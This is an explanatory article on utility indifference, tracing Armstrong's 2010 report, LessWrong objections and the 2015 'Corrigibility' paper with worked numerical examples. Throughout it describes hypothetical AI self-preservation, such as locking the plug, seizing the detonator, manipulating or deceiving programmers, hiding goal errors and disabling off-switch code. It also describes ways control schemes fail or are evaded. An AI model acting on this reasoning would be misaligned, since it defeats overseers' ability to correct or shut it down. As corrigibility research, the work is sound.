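# Utility indifference, from Stuart Armstrong's 2010 Oxford report to the 2015 Corrigibility paper

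## Why a goal-directed AI would resist being switched off

Utility indifference is a way of adjusting an AI's goals so that the AI gains nothing by preventing its own shutdown and nothing by causing it. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), set it out in a short report in 2010. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, took the idea up, and in October 2014 they and Armstrong released a joint paper, "Corrigibility", which restated it and criticised it. (Corrigibility is an agent's disposition to tolerate or assist its makers' attempts to correct it or switch it off.)

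Utility indifference is meant for a machine that forecasts the results of its possible actions and picks the action with the best forecast. A kettle does nothing to stay plugged in, but basic decision theory shows why nearly any goal would give this kind of machine a reason to keep its power on.

### Utility, expectation and constants

A utility function assigns every possible outcome a number representing how much an agent values it. An expected utility maximiser is an agent that picks the action whose outcomes have the highest average utility, weighted by probability.

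The stock example is a chess robot. Steve Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, gives it a utility function that rewards winning as many games as possible against good players. To put some invented numbers on this, let utility be the number of games the robot wins next year. A good tournament calendar means 120 wins and a poor one means 80, with equal probability. There is also an even chance, whatever the calendar, that the owner pulls the plug on New Year's Day, after which the robot wins nothing. If the robot simply carries on, its expected utility is

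$$0.25 \times 120 + 0.25 \times 80 + 0.5 \times 0 = 50.$$

Now suppose the robot could spend December fitting a lock to the socket. The lost practice costs it five games in either kind of year, but the chance of unplugging falls from 50% to 10%. The expected utility of fitting the lock is

$$0.45 \times 115 + 0.45 \times 75 + 0.1 \times 0 = 85.5,$$

so an expected utility maximiser fits the lock.

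A conditional expectation averages over only those outcomes in which some condition holds, after dividing their probabilities by the probability of the condition so that they again add up to one. The notation is $E[U \mid A]$, the expectation of $U$ given $A$. For the robot that carries on as normal, the expectation given that the plug stays in is 100, and the expectation given that the owner pulls it is 0. Weighting each by its probability recovers the overall figure:

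$$E[U] = P(\text{on}) \cdot E[U \mid \text{on}] + P(\text{off}) \cdot E[U \mid \text{off}] = 0.5 \times 100 + 0.5 \times 0 = 50.$$

Conditional expectations have one feature that catches people out. Suppose the owner reads the calendar first, and pulls the plug four times in five when it is poor but only once in five when it is good. A plug still in the wall on 2 January is then evidence of a good calendar, with probability 0.8, and the expectation given "on" rises from 100 to 0.8 × 120 + 0.2 × 80 = 112. The calendar itself is no better than it was. The condition has filtered out most of the bad years. (One of the later objections to utility indifference depends on exactly this.)

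Adding the same constant to every utility doesn't change the robot's choice. If every outcome gains 1,000, its two options score 1,050 and 1,085.5, so the gap is still 35.5 and the robot still fits the lock. The probabilities of an action's outcomes add up to one, so the constant raises the expected utility of every action by the same amount. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number does not reorder the options either. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) combines these facts by stating that $s \cdot U + c$ encodes the same preferences over bets as $U$, for any positive $s$ and any $c$. Giving the robot the same bonus in all circumstances therefore can't make it content with being unplugged. A bonus added only to the outcomes where the owner pulls the plug can change its choice, because its actions affect how likely it is to receive the bonus. Utility indifference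 uses selective additions of this kind.

The usual argument that an AI would have a utility function relies on a theorem from economics. According to the version in Omohundro (2009), *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a talk he gave in March 2008, an agent must behave as if it maximises the expected value of some utility function, or else it can be exploited, losing resources and getting nothing it values in return. His example is someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and who drives in circles burning fuel. Omohundro also predicts that an AI able to rewrite itself would look for such weaknesses and remove them, so that even a system with a messy original design would drift towards being an expected utility maximiser.

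The forecast is much less secure than the theorem, and Armstrong's method needs more than either provides. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) cites Omohundro for the view that an AI with a utility function is the most likely case, then assumes that the designers can check and change that function. The method would not work on an agent that merely behaves as if it had a utility function but has no such function in its code to edit.

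### Reasons to stay on and to stay the same

The robot in the example fits the lock because it plays no chess in the futures where it is off, not because it fears death or its utility function values survival. With these numbers it would give up as many as 44 games to get the lock, since 0.9 × (100 − 44) is 50.4, which is still more than 50. Omohundro considers the roboticist's standard reassurance that one can always unplug the robot. He argues that if the robot expects the roboticist to keep trying, stopping the roboticist permanently becomes a useful subgoal, because a utility function about chess gives murder no negative weight.

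The calculation gives the same result if the goal is curing diseases or proving theorems instead of playing chess, provided that the agent can do more for the goal while running than while off. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, the paper behind the 2008 talk, calls tendencies like resisting shutdown "drives" and argues that they will appear in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design unless something explicitly counteracts them. Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, makes a more guarded version of this claim. He dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge, and instead says that agents have instrumental reasons to stay in existence, because doing so is useful for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations.

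Bostrom's wording better shows when the argument applies. He argues that an agent has reason to preserve itself if its goal extends into the future and it could advance that goal by continuing to exist. An agent whose task ends in the next minute has little to lose from a shutdown tomorrow, and one that expects a replacement to do the job better might even welcome being shut down. He also points out that software can copy itself or switch bodies, so an AI may care little about one particular machine as long as something with the same goal carries on elsewhere. In that case, switching off the machine would not stop the pursuit of the goal.

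An agent has a similar reason to protect its goal. Omohundro imagines someone trying to alter the robot's utility function so that it also plays checkers. The robot evaluates the change with its current utility function, which counts only chess games, and so judges it a loss. Bostrom calls the resulting aim goal-content integrity, and he thinks it is more fundamental than survival for an artificial agent.

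In a draft of "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter published in 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2006) writes that he would not knowingly swallow a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he currently prefers that people not die. He meant this to be encouraging, in reply to opponents who held that safe AI was impossible because any powerful AI could rewrite its own code and so break whatever constraints its makers had built in. He argued that the ability to change one's goals is not a motive to change them, and that an AI with good goals would want to keep them. But the same reasoning applies equally to an AI with bad goals, or with goals that are slightly off because a programmer made a mistake.

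Soares and colleagues examine that second case further. Suppose an agent maximises $U$ and learns that its programmers had meant to give it a different function, $U^*$. This doesn't change what the agent values, but it does tell the agent that the programmers will probably try to replace $U$. Because that change rates poorly according to $U$, the agent has an incentive to hide the discrepancy. At worst, it maximises $U^*$ while the programmers could still correct it, then goes back to $U$.

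Omohundro lists three exceptions in his talk: a utility function that refers to its own stored value, a function so bulky that deleting unused parts saves resources, and a conflict in which an agent gains by visibly committing itself to retaliate. Bostrom adds others, including an agent that wants to become a different sort of agent, such as a more compassionate one. In his 2013 piece, Omohundro also allows that a system facing destruction might accept a changed goal as the lesser loss. None of these exceptions would make an AI generally willing to let its makers fix their mistakes.

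### Why the off switch does not settle it

Armstrong's 2010 report argues that even a good off switch would not be enough to control an AI. It opens with a person in a room with a finger on a detonator, ready to blow the AI up at the slightest hint of defection. Armstrong writes that this only obliges the AI to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person before it misbehaves, which he calls "merely a slight extra difficulty" for an extremely intelligent AI. He cites Yudkowsky's chapter here, together with a paper on "Oracle AI" that he was then preparing with Bostrom, Toby Ord and Anders Sandberg.

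The switch fails because it is part of the world that the agent plans about. An expected utility maximiser treats the owner pressing the button as an event like any other, which its actions can make more or less likely. Soares and colleagues name several actions that make it less likely. The agent could disable the shutdown code, physically block the button, or psychologically manipulate the programmers so that they never want to press it. It could also build new agents without shutdown buttons, in which case the original button would still work but would no longer matter much.

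A goal-directed AI would also have reason to disable an off switch built into its software. Arbital's article *Utility indifference* considers a function in the AI's code that suspends it when someone presses a button. An agent that later gained the ability to modify itself would remove the function, and might try to conceal that the button had stopped working. Omohundro made a similar argument in 2008 about attempts to stop an AI from improving itself. An AI that can't access its machine code may write a new layer of software on top and improve that, and one given an aversion to altering itself may build a proxy to do the work.

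One could also penalise tampering by subtracting a large amount of utility whenever the agent deceives its programmers or blocks the button. Soares and colleagues object that the agent would still have its original reason to keep the programmers from interfering, so it would have an incentive to search for a way of influencing them that falls outside the written definition of "deception". They think it is a mistake to run such a search at all, even if the designers expect it to fail.

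This argument applies to capable agents. Soares and colleagues say it is straightforward to make a simpler, less powerful program shut down at the press of a button, and that the difficulty begins when an agent has enough autonomy and general intelligence to consider the alternatives. Their argument is also theoretical; it rests on what follows from a utility function, not on experiments. But if it is right, stronger locks and bigger explosives address the wrong part of the system. Armstrong proposed leaving the detonator as it was and changing the utility function so that the AI would gain nothing by interfering with the detonator.

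### The institutes and the authors

The philosopher Bostrom directed FHI, a research institute at Oxford attached to the Faculty of Philosophy and the Oxford Martin School. Some of the joint paper's vocabulary comes from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

MIRI was called the Singularity Institute until 2013. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues wrote in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that it aimed to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from an "intelligence explosion", in which machines smart enough to improve themselves keep doing so and far surpass human intelligence. Much of its work was on "Friendly AI", Yudkowsky's term both for AI with motivations that its makers have specified and for the techniques needed to build it.

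Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong wrote "Corrigibility". Armstrong listed FHI as his affiliation; his 2010 report gives only his name and an email address. The other three were at MIRI, whose release notice, *New paper*, lists them as its Friendly AI research team. Yudkowsky had been a research fellow there when it was still the Singularity Institute. Soares is the first author and presented the work at the conference.

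The documents run as follows.

- 2010: Armstrong's report "Utility indifference", five pages long.
- 2010 to 2012: objections on the discussion site LessWrong.
- 2012 to 2014: the writings through which the idea entered MIRI's research programme.
- 18 October 2014: MIRI releases "Corrigibility".
- October 2014: a proposal to repair the technique.
- 25–26 January 2015: the workshops of the AAAI artificial intelligence conference in Austin, Texas. The workshop on AI and ethics had accepted both "Corrigibility" and a companion paper by Armstrong, which the joint paper lists as forthcoming under the title "AI Motivated Value Selection".

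## Armstrong's 2010 report: making an AI indifferent to one event

Armstrong's report (FHI Technical Report 2010-1) concerns an AI whose motivations nobody fully knows. Its makers hope it will cooperate with humanity. If it won't, they hope to blow it up with the detonator before it defects, meaning turns against them to pursue its own ends.

Armstrong asks the reader to imagine that the AI is indifferent to whether the explosives go off but otherwise unchanged. It might still decide to defect. But capturing the detonator is an extra step that could go wrong, so the AI would most likely skip it, and the person in the room would still have a working detonator when the AI defected.

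### Two plans for defecting

Some invented numbers help here. Let a successful defection be worth 100 to the AI, and let destruction, or any other failure, be worth 0. The AI could seize the detonator and then defect, which works 60% of the time. Or it could defect at once, which works 80% of the time provided that nobody blows it up. People who still hold the detonator blow it up with probability 0.9. Under the AI's original utility function, $u$, the plans score

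$$\text{seize first: } 0.6 \times 100 = 60, \qquad \text{defect at once: } 0.1 \times 0.8 \times 100 = 8,$$

so the AI goes for the detonator, although that is the harder plan.

The simplest remedy would be to raise the value of destruction by hand until it matched the value of defecting. With these numbers, a programmer could assign 80 to any explosion that follows an immediate defection, and the second plan would then score 80 instead of 8. Armstrong rejects this because the programmer would have to know exactly how much utility the AI gets from defection, and anyone who knew that would do better to set it to zero or minus infinity, which would make the explosives unnecessary. The problem only arises when the utility function is too complicated for people to follow and "defection" is too complicated for them to define. Armstrong therefore needs a procedure that sets the right value without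 anyone having to know it.

### Event X

Armstrong's solution is to pick one well-defined chance event, which he calls $X$, and make the AI indifferent to how it turns out. $X = 1$ with probability $p$ and $X = 0$ with probability $1 - p$. The designers set the explosives to go off if $X = 1$, and make $p$ very high. They need access to the AI's utility function but don't need to understand it.

*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes the wiring more fully. Pressing the button sends a signal along a wire, where a random event either lets the signal through or blocks it. The designers have to define only this event for the AI, not "pressing the button" or "being shut down". The event is extremely unlikely to block the signal, so the button works in practice.

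In the example, suppose that people always press the button when they see the AI defect, and that the signal gets through nine times in ten. The 0.9 is then the value of $p$. (Armstrong would want it much closer to 1.)

### The new utility function

Armstrong writes $\Omega$ for the set of all possible worlds, where a world is a complete history, including the future. The worlds in which the event $X$ happens form the subset $\Omega_X$. The worlds where $X$ never happens include those where the AI captures the detonator or nobody ever presses the button, so no signal reaches the random device.

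He groups the worlds in $\Omega_X$ into classes that share the same history up to $X$. Each class $E$ divides into $E_1$, the worlds where $X = 1$, and $E_0$, the worlds where $X = 0$. In the example, one class might hold all the worlds where the AI defects at noon in a particular way and the person presses the button a second later. In $E_1$ the explosives go off, while in $E_0$ the wire blocks the signal and the AI carries on, succeeding in 80% of cases.

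The next ingredient is the average utility of a set of worlds. Armstrong writes this as a capital $U$, which here stands for an average and not for the utility function itself:

$$U(S) = \frac{1}{P(S)} \int_S P(\omega)\, u(\omega)\, d\omega.$$

This is the conditional expectation of $u$ given $S$. A utility function is indifferent between two sets with no worlds in common when their averages are equal. Moving probability from one set to the other then doesn't change expected utility.

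The new utility function, $v$, agrees with $u$ almost everywhere:

$$v(\omega) = \begin{cases} u(\omega) & \text{if } \omega \text{ is outside } \Omega_X \text{ or in some } E_0,\\ u(\omega) - U(E_1) + U(E_0) & \text{if } \omega \text{ is in } E_1. \end{cases}$$

Each world where $X = 1$ loses the average utility of the $X = 1$ half of its class and gains the average of the $X = 0$ half. The proof that this produces indifference is one line long. The correction term is the same for every world in $E_1$, so it shifts the average of $E_1$ by exactly that amount. Writing $V$ for averages of $v$,

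$$V(E_1) = U(E_1) - U(E_1) + U(E_0) = U(E_0) = V(E_0).$$

In the example, $U(E_1)$ is 0 and $U(E_0)$ is 80, so $v$ adds 80 to each world where people blow the AI up after an immediate defection. The plan to seize the detonator keeps its old score, because a seized detonator means that $X$ never takes place. The comparison is now

$$\text{seize first: } 60, \qquad \text{defect at once: } 0.9 \times 80 + 0.1 \times 80 = 80,$$

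and the AI leaves the detonator alone. Nobody had to type in the 80, because the filter computes it from $u$.

The people are much better off under $v$. Under $u$, the AI seized the detonator and won 60% of the time. Under $v$, it expects 80 units of utility but takes over only when the wire blocks the signal and the defection also works, which happens 8% of the time.

### Why each history needs its own correction

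A single correction, equal to the difference between the average utility of all the worlds where $X = 0$ and that of all the worlds where $X = 1$, would be simpler but would fail as soon as the AI learned something. Suppose the AI thinks there is an even chance that a copy of itself is running elsewhere. Survival is worth 100 either way. Destruction is worth 90 if there is a copy to carry on the work and 0 if there isn't. The overall averages are 45 for $X = 1$ and 100 for $X = 0$, so the correction is 55, and at first the AI is indifferent.

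If the AI then learns that there is no copy, destruction scores 0 + 55 = 55 against 100 for survival, so the AI again has a reason to tamper with the detonator. If it finds a copy instead, destruction scores 90 + 55 = 145, and it has a reason to get itself blown up. Sorting by history avoids both results. The history without a copy gets a correction of 100 and the history with one gets a correction of 10, so destruction is worth 100 in each.

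The direction of the correction also matters. As Armstrong notes in the 2015 paper, giving the $X = 1$ worlds the value of the $X = 0$ worlds makes the AI behave as though the signal will never get through, even though its beliefs stay accurate. The reverse correction would also make the AI indifferent, but it would behave as though the signal always got through. In the example, defecting at once would score 0, and the AI would seize the detonator. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, later proved a related result: an agent acts as if an event were impossible when its reward is a fixed constant wherever that event occurs and the agent can't influence the event's probability.

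### The odds drop out

The report's main theorem is that an agent maximising $v$ makes the same decisions before $X$ whatever the value of $p$. Armstrong's proof considers what the agent might learn in the meantime. New information rules some worlds out. But the worlds in a class have identical histories until $X$, so nothing that happens before $X$ can rule out some of them and leave the others. A class survives whole or goes whole, and in the classes that survive, $V(E_1)$ still equals $V(E_0)$. Each of these classes is therefore worth

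$$p\,V(E_1) + (1-p)\,V(E_0) = U(E_0),$$

which doesn't depend on $p$. The worlds outside $\Omega_X$ don't involve $p$ either, so it has no effect on how the agent ranks its plans.

Under the original function, defecting at once scores $80(1-p)$, which beats 60 only if $p$ is below 0.25. If the detonator is more reliable than that, the AI tries to seize it, and the gap between the two scores widens as $p$ rises. Under $v$, defecting at once scores 80 for every $p$, so the designers can make the detonator more reliable without giving the AI any new reason to interfere. If they raise $p$ to 0.999, the AI behaves just as before, and its real chance of taking over falls from 8% to 0.08%.

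### Choosing the event

The formal definition allows any event that has a probability, and Armstrong's list includes a coin toss and the future value of the stock market. But in his notes on implementation, he recommends a quantum measurement.

The first is that $p$ should stay constant. The probability of heads in a coin toss partly reflects ignorance about how hard the thumb flicked and how far the coin will fall. A sufficiently observant AI could work those things out, and its estimate of $p$ would then change. On the usual understanding of quantum mechanics, the AI could not work out the result of a measurement in advance, however much it observed.

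The second reason is that the AI might work out in advance that the signal is certain to get through. The worlds in $E_0$ would then have a total probability of zero, and computing their average utility would mean dividing zero by zero. Depending on the code, this could cause errors, and Armstrong sees no point in adding another place where the system could fail. If a quantum device is not available, he would settle for a coin toss in a chaotic environment.

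This also explains why Armstrong keeps the random event, even though a plain wire would make the explosives more reliable. In 2015 he wrote that one could set the chance of a block to zero, but that this might interfere with the AI's computation of counterfactuals. The AI evaluates its own destruction by considering what would happen if the signal were blocked, which requires some possible world, however improbable, in which the wire blocks it.

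Another problem with using a stock market is that an AI with money could move it. Armstrong and O'Rourke call an event "unriggable" if its probability is the same whatever policy the agent follows. The 2010 report doesn't use this term, but one of its proofs assumes that $X$ is independent of everything before it. A quantum measurement in a sealed device nearly meets this condition, but only while the AI can't get at the device.

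### Who sorts the worlds

Adding $v$ to the code is a simple change, but sorting every possible world by its history up to $X$ is hard, and Armstrong doubts that people could do it. The AI would be far better at it, but he thinks giving it the job is potentially dangerous, especially while it is improving both itself and its model of the world.

A lemma makes the problem easier by showing that the sorting can begin roughly. Because $X$ is independent of what came before, every class splits between its two halves in the same ratio,

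$$\frac{P(E_1)}{P(E_0)} = \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Take several classes together, and let $S_1$ and $S_0$ be all their $X = 1$ worlds and all their $X = 0$ worlds. Each class has the same weight in the average over $S_1$ as in the average over $S_0$, and the classes match one by one, so $V(S_1) = V(S_0)$. (The printed proof gets $p$ and $1 - p$ the wrong way round in places, but the slips cancel.)

An AI that can't yet tell two histories apart may therefore use one correction for both and replace it with two when it learns to distinguish them. The value it had already calculated for the pair will still be right. In the example of the copy, the single correction of 55 did harm only because the AI kept using it after learning to tell the histories apart.

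Armstrong also derives a test for the designers from this lemma. If they have a cruder version of the AI's utility function that people can understand, they can pick any group of histories they can recognise and check that the two averages agree. A mismatch would show that the filter had stopped working, but a match is weaker evidence because a faulty filter can pass the test on a coarse group. For example, the single correction of 55 passes if the testers put the two histories in the same group.

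### An AI that rewrites itself

So far, the AI has kept the utility function its designers gave it. Armstrong's last section is about an AI that redesigns itself, possibly including its utility function. He expects it to replace that function if it judges that doing so will serve its current goals.

Armstrong calls the operation that turns $u$ into $v$ a filter, $F$, so that $v = F(u)$. Applying the filter a second time changes nothing, because the two averages already match and the correction is zero. Any utility function that the filter leaves unchanged is indifferent to $X$. The designers can therefore monitor the AI by checking that $F$ leaves each new utility function it adopts unchanged. If $F$ sits in one central, easily inspected piece of code, Armstrong thinks it would be hard for the AI to drop the filter while deceiving the designers, especially since its utility function would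 be indifferent to $X$ when it began the attempt.

Armstrong writes that it "feels evident" that an indifferent AI will replace its utility function with another indifferent one, unless it has some outside reason not to, such as another agent that swears to blow up any AI with this kind of filter. The numbers in the detonator example give his intuition some support. A successor that maximised the unfiltered $u$ would waste effort on seizing the detonator, and that plan scores 60 under $v$, against 80 for a successor that kept the filter. But this support depends on the wasted effort, because if seizing the detonator first also worked 80% of the time, the two successors would score equally under $v$ and the AI would have no reason to prefer the one with the filter.

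Armstrong warns that the assumption "is not automatically true", and that the AI could undermine indifference while leaving the filter in place. For example, it could raise the utility of defecting in worlds outside $\Omega_X$, which the filter doesn't affect. Suppose a rewritten AI valued defection with a captured detonator at 150 instead of 100. Seizing the detonator would then score 90, more than the 80 for defecting at once, even though the new function would pass every test for indifference to $X$. It is hard to see why an AI maximising $v$ would make this change, since it is worse by the AI's current standards. But the example shows that checking for the filter is not enough. Armstrong proves that $v$ is indifferent, but not that an AI with $v$ will stay that way, and he ends by calling for great care with self-improving systems.

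### Limits of the proposal

The filter does not stop the AI from defecting. When readers discussed the report on LessWrong, in a thread titled *utility indifference 2010 by fhi researcher*, Armstrong wrote that the AI will still try to grab the nuclear missiles or "hack the president", but that to the AI the detonator is "effectively just an inert lump". The man in the shed with the explosives would be a low priority for the AI, perhaps low enough for him to react in time.

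The filter can even make defection more likely. Give the AI in the example a third option, cooperating, worth 70. Under $u$ it cooperates, because 70 beats both 60 and 8. Under $v$ it defects at once, because that scores 80, and so it has an 8% chance of taking over where before it would not have tried. Armstrong accepted this in the same thread, saying that once the AI is indifferent to the explosives, they no longer deter it and serve only as a safeguard for humanity. He suggested adding a second batch of explosives to which the AI is not indifferent, as separate from the first as possible. The AI would have the usual reasons to disable the second batch, but that needn't lead it to the first.

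The AI also has no reason to look after the equipment. Armstrong noted in 2015 that it may dismantle the button if it needs the raw materials. In the example, if the scrap metal raised the AI's chance of a successful defection only from 80% to 81%, the AI would still take the detonator apart, because that would score 81 and leaving it alone would score 80. Armstrong concluded that indifference has to be combined with more active measures.

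The proposal asks for no cooperation from the AI at any point. Nothing in $v$ tells it to stop working when the signal arrives. If the signal got through and the explosives turned out to be damp, the AI would be in a world where its utility was $u$ plus a constant, and a constant doesn't affect its choices, so it would carry on as before. People have to notice the defection, press the button in time and have enough explosive to finish the job. (The 2014 paper deals with a different arrangement, in which the AI receives a second utility function that rewards it for shutting itself down.)

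The filter also covers only one event, $X$. The AI may still care a great deal about other events, such as a power cut or a second detonator on another circuit, and it will plan around those as usual.

In the LessWrong thread, Armstrong called the scheme "nothing like a complete solution" and expected people to use it for subtler purposes than blowing things up. He had in mind an "Oracle", an AI that only answers questions and might slant its answers to manipulate their readers. Its designers could pass each answer through a random process with a tiny chance of erasing it, then make the Oracle assign the same value to worlds where someone reads the answer as to worlds where the process erases it. The Oracle would then gain nothing from the effect of its words on the reader.

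## Objections raised on LessWrong, 2010 to 2012

Armstrong introduced utility indifference to LessWrong in a 2010 post, using a slightly earlier version of the filter than the one in his report. He admitted that he had first tried a single correction for all histories, until Bostrom pointed out the flaw. Readers argued with him under this post and in later threads. Some of their objections came from misreadings, but he often explained the filter more plainly in his replies than in the report.

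### What the designers have to know

Armstrong's report begins with an AI whose makers are unsure of its motivations. Several readers objected that designers who don't know the AI's utility function have nothing to filter, while those who do know it can just check whether it ranks the outcomes they want above the ones they don't. One reader added that a real AI's utility function would probably be spread across a huge number of inputs and internal calculations rather than kept in a separate piece of code.

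Armstrong replied that having a function is completely different from knowing where it will lead. People have little grasp of the range of possible outcomes, so they could have the whole function and still not see what an AI would do with it. The filter uses only the numbers that the function returns. This resolves the dilemma, but it doesn't answer the reader who doubted that the function would be separable.

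In another exchange, he used a chess program to show that an AI need not calculate the averages in the correction term. If the correction cancels whatever the first three moves gain or lose, the program can maximise the adjusted function by playing those moves at random and then playing for material advantage as usual, without calculating an expected utility.

Another reader thought the sorting by history was unnecessary and suggested letting the value of being stopped track the value of carrying on as new information came in. Armstrong took this to mean a utility function that changes with new information. He objected that outsiders could exploit such an AI by choosing what to tell it, and that the AI might avoid learning certain facts. The reader had meant a fixed rule under which only the value of being stopped changes. Armstrong apologised for the confusion but maintained that a fixed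 rule would still need the sorting.

### Changing beliefs instead of utilities

A more searching comment proposed leaving the utility function alone and altering the AI's prior, the probability it gives each possible world before it sees any evidence. The commenter would set the probability of every world where $X = 1$ to zero and scale up the worlds where $X = 0$ to make up the difference. In the report's notation, the new prior is

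$$P'(\omega) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } X = 1 \text{ in } \omega,\\ P(\omega)/(1-p) & \text{if } X = 0 \text{ in } \omega,\\ P(\omega) & \text{if } X \text{ never happens in } \omega. \end{cases}$$

In the detonator example, where $p$ is 0.9, an AI that defects immediately actually has a 90% chance of being blown up, an 8% chance of taking over and a 2% chance of failing for some other reason. Under the altered prior, it puts these chances at 0%, 80% and 20%, so its original utility function gives immediate defection a score of 0.8 × 100 = 80. The plan to seize the detonator first still scores 60, because $X$ never happens in those worlds. The filter produces the same two scores.

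The match is general. Take a class $E$ of worlds that share a history up to $X$. The filter gives both halves of the class the average $U(E_0)$, so the class contributes $P(E) \cdot U(E_0)$ to a plan's expected utility. The altered prior removes the $X = 1$ half and raises the probability of the other half from $(1-p)P(E)$ to $P(E)$, so the contribution is again $P(E) \cdot U(E_0)$. Every plan therefore gets the same score by either method. (The commenter multiplies all the $X = 0$ worlds by one factor, so this works only if the odds of $X$ are the same in every class, as they are with Armstrong's quantum device.)

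Armstrong agreed about the behaviour, but he didn't want to make the AI believe something false. A superintelligent AI might work out that people had tampered with its prior, and why. It would still prefer $X = 0$ to $X = 1$, so it might try to correct the prior. An AI with the filter has accurate beliefs, so it has no false prior to correct.

The two methods also differ after the event. Suppose that the signal gets through but the explosives are too damp to detonate. An AI with the altered prior gave this outcome zero probability, so updating its beliefs by Bayes' rule would require dividing by zero. An AI with the filter can update normally, because it has seen the more likely of two possible outcomes.

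In another thread, a critic challenged Armstrong to name any case in which changing the prior and changing the utilities lead to different behaviour, and argued that if there is none, one method can hardly be safe and the other dangerous. Armstrong had worried that changing one probability would mean adjusting every conditional and combined probability that depends on it, but he conceded that the two methods might be equivalent.

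Elsewhere, Armstrong used a coin to distinguish more sharply between manipulating an AI's beliefs and manipulating its rewards. An AI that starts out believing that a fair coin has a 2/3 probability of landing heads will move towards 1/2 as it studies the coin. An AI that knows the coin is fair, but gets double the reward in worlds where it lands heads, will go on acting as if the probability were 2/3 however much it learns. Armstrong concluded that the two kinds of manipulation have the same effect only when one outcome gets no weight at all. Utility indifference meets that condition, so the critic was right about what the AI does before $X$. Armstrong's remaining case concerns an AI that is still running after the event or inspects its own beliefs, and a self-improving AI might well do both.

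The commenter who proposed the altered prior had mainly wanted to see what a filtered AI would do, and wasn't reassured by the answer. The person with the detonator may have other ways to stop the AI, such as phoning the power station, so the AI would still avoid alarming this person and would appear cooperative until it could survive anything people might try.

The detonator example supports this. Suppose that a person who sees the AI defect also calls the power station, and that the call stops the AI half the time. Immediate defection now scores 40 under the filter instead of 80. Seizing the person and the detonator first still scores 60, so the AI does that, even though it is indifferent to the explosives. Armstrong conceded that ignoring the explosives might make little difference to the outcome, "but maybe some", because the AI might deal with the other countermeasures first.

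### The lottery

Another critic thought the scheme was simply broken. Suppose that an agent is indifferent to dying tomorrow, and someone offers it a lottery ticket that wins 99 units of utility with probability 1% and loses 1 unit with probability 99%. The ticket is worth

$$0.01 \times 99 + 0.99 \times (-1) = 0,$$

so the agent has no reason to buy it. But suppose that the agent buys the ticket and commits itself to dying if it loses. The only worlds in which it survives are then those in which it wins, and the average utility of those worlds is 99. Indifference gives the worlds where it dies the same average, so the plan appears to score

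$$0.01 \times 99 + 0.99 \times 99 = 99.$$

An agent that reasoned like this would buy tickets all day and arrange its own death after each loss.

Other readers replied that the agent values dying after a loss exactly as much as living after a loss, so death can't turn a loss into a win. The critic agreed that the agent would have no reason to kill itself after losing, but said that it could commit itself beforehand, and then made the example more precise. At midnight, the agent learns whether anyone tried to kill it during the day, and it is indifferent to the answer. It builds a second agent that plays a lottery at 11 pm, tries to kill the first agent if the ticket loses, and otherwise sends the first agent the winnings at 1 am. The first agent then blocks all its own observations until midnight.

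Armstrong's post put two worlds in the same class if the AI could not tell them apart by any observation before $X$. The critic blindfolded the agent so that it would see nothing and could not tell a winning ticket from a losing one. The critic therefore put all the lottery's outcomes in one class. Within that class, "nobody tried to kill me" means that the ticket won.

Armstrong replied that the filter doesn't make an agent indifferent to attempts on its life. It makes the agent indifferent to the result of one quantum event inside the detonator. The second agent can only set off the detonator, and it does so only after the ticket has lost. The device then either passes the signal or blocks it, and the lottery is lost in both cases. The average utility of the worlds where the device blocks the signal is −1, so that is the value the filter copies. (For simplicity, this ignores any cost of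 dying other than the lost lottery.) The worlds where the ticket wins contain no $X$, and the filter leaves them alone. The plan therefore scores

$$0.01 \times 99 + 0.99 \times \big(p \times (-1) + (1-p) \times (-1)\big) = 0,$$

exactly what the ticket was worth without the threat of death.

The blindfold makes no difference here, because every world in which $X$ happens is one where the ticket has already lost. The critic's version had compared an attempted killing with no attempt, and the lottery decided which of those took place. It was the same trap as the chess robot's calendar, where the plug staying in the wall was evidence of a good year. A signal blocked by a sealed quantum device is not evidence about a lottery. The critic conceded, and put part of the confusion down to the post's definition in terms of observations. (A coin toss does similar work in one of the 2014 paper's objections.)

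Armstrong also explained in his answer that bribing the AI would not make it prefer either outcome of $X$. A reward promised for $X = 0$ raises the average utility of the $X = 0$ worlds, and the filter adds the same increase to the $X = 1$ worlds. If the reward is promised for $X = 1$ instead, the correction subtracts it, so it has no effect.

The promise of a reward can still change which plan the AI chooses. Suppose someone offers the AI in the detonator example 10 units if the wire blocks the signal. Immediate defection then scores 90 instead of 80, although the AI will collect the reward only one time in ten. Armstrong thought the only ways to break the indifference itself were to manipulate the odds of quantum events or to offer the AI a reward for giving it up.

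### Successors

In a 2011 thread about the report, a commenter suggested that the hard part would be getting the AI to extend the disabling mechanism to the "successors and siblings" it builds. The commenter thought a useful AI would probably spread beyond one building with explosives under it, creating more data centres and putting pieces of its intelligence into people's phones and cars. To keep the original safeguard, the AI would have to make sure that people could disable all of these as well.

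Armstrong answered that an AI indifferent to being blown up should build successors that are also indifferent, and asked "why would it want its siblings to care about something it doesn't?" He had assumed the same in his report, but warned that it might not hold. In another exchange, he said that the designers of a "seed AI", one built to improve itself, could build in indifference early and be certain, under broad conditions, that the AI would keep it.

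But Armstrong made a point in the commenter's favor in his 2010 post, where he wrote that indifference would not be an evolutionarily stable strategy because indifferent AIs have weaknesses that other AIs lack. If some successors lost the filter by accident, they might outcompete those that kept it.

The commenter was talking about the whole mechanism, including the means of disabling each new machine, while Armstrong's reply was about the machines' motives. He saw no reason for the AI to make its successors care about the explosives. The exchange did not settle whether the AI would have any reason to make sure they didn't care, or to fit them with explosives in the first place. The 2014 paper returned to that question.

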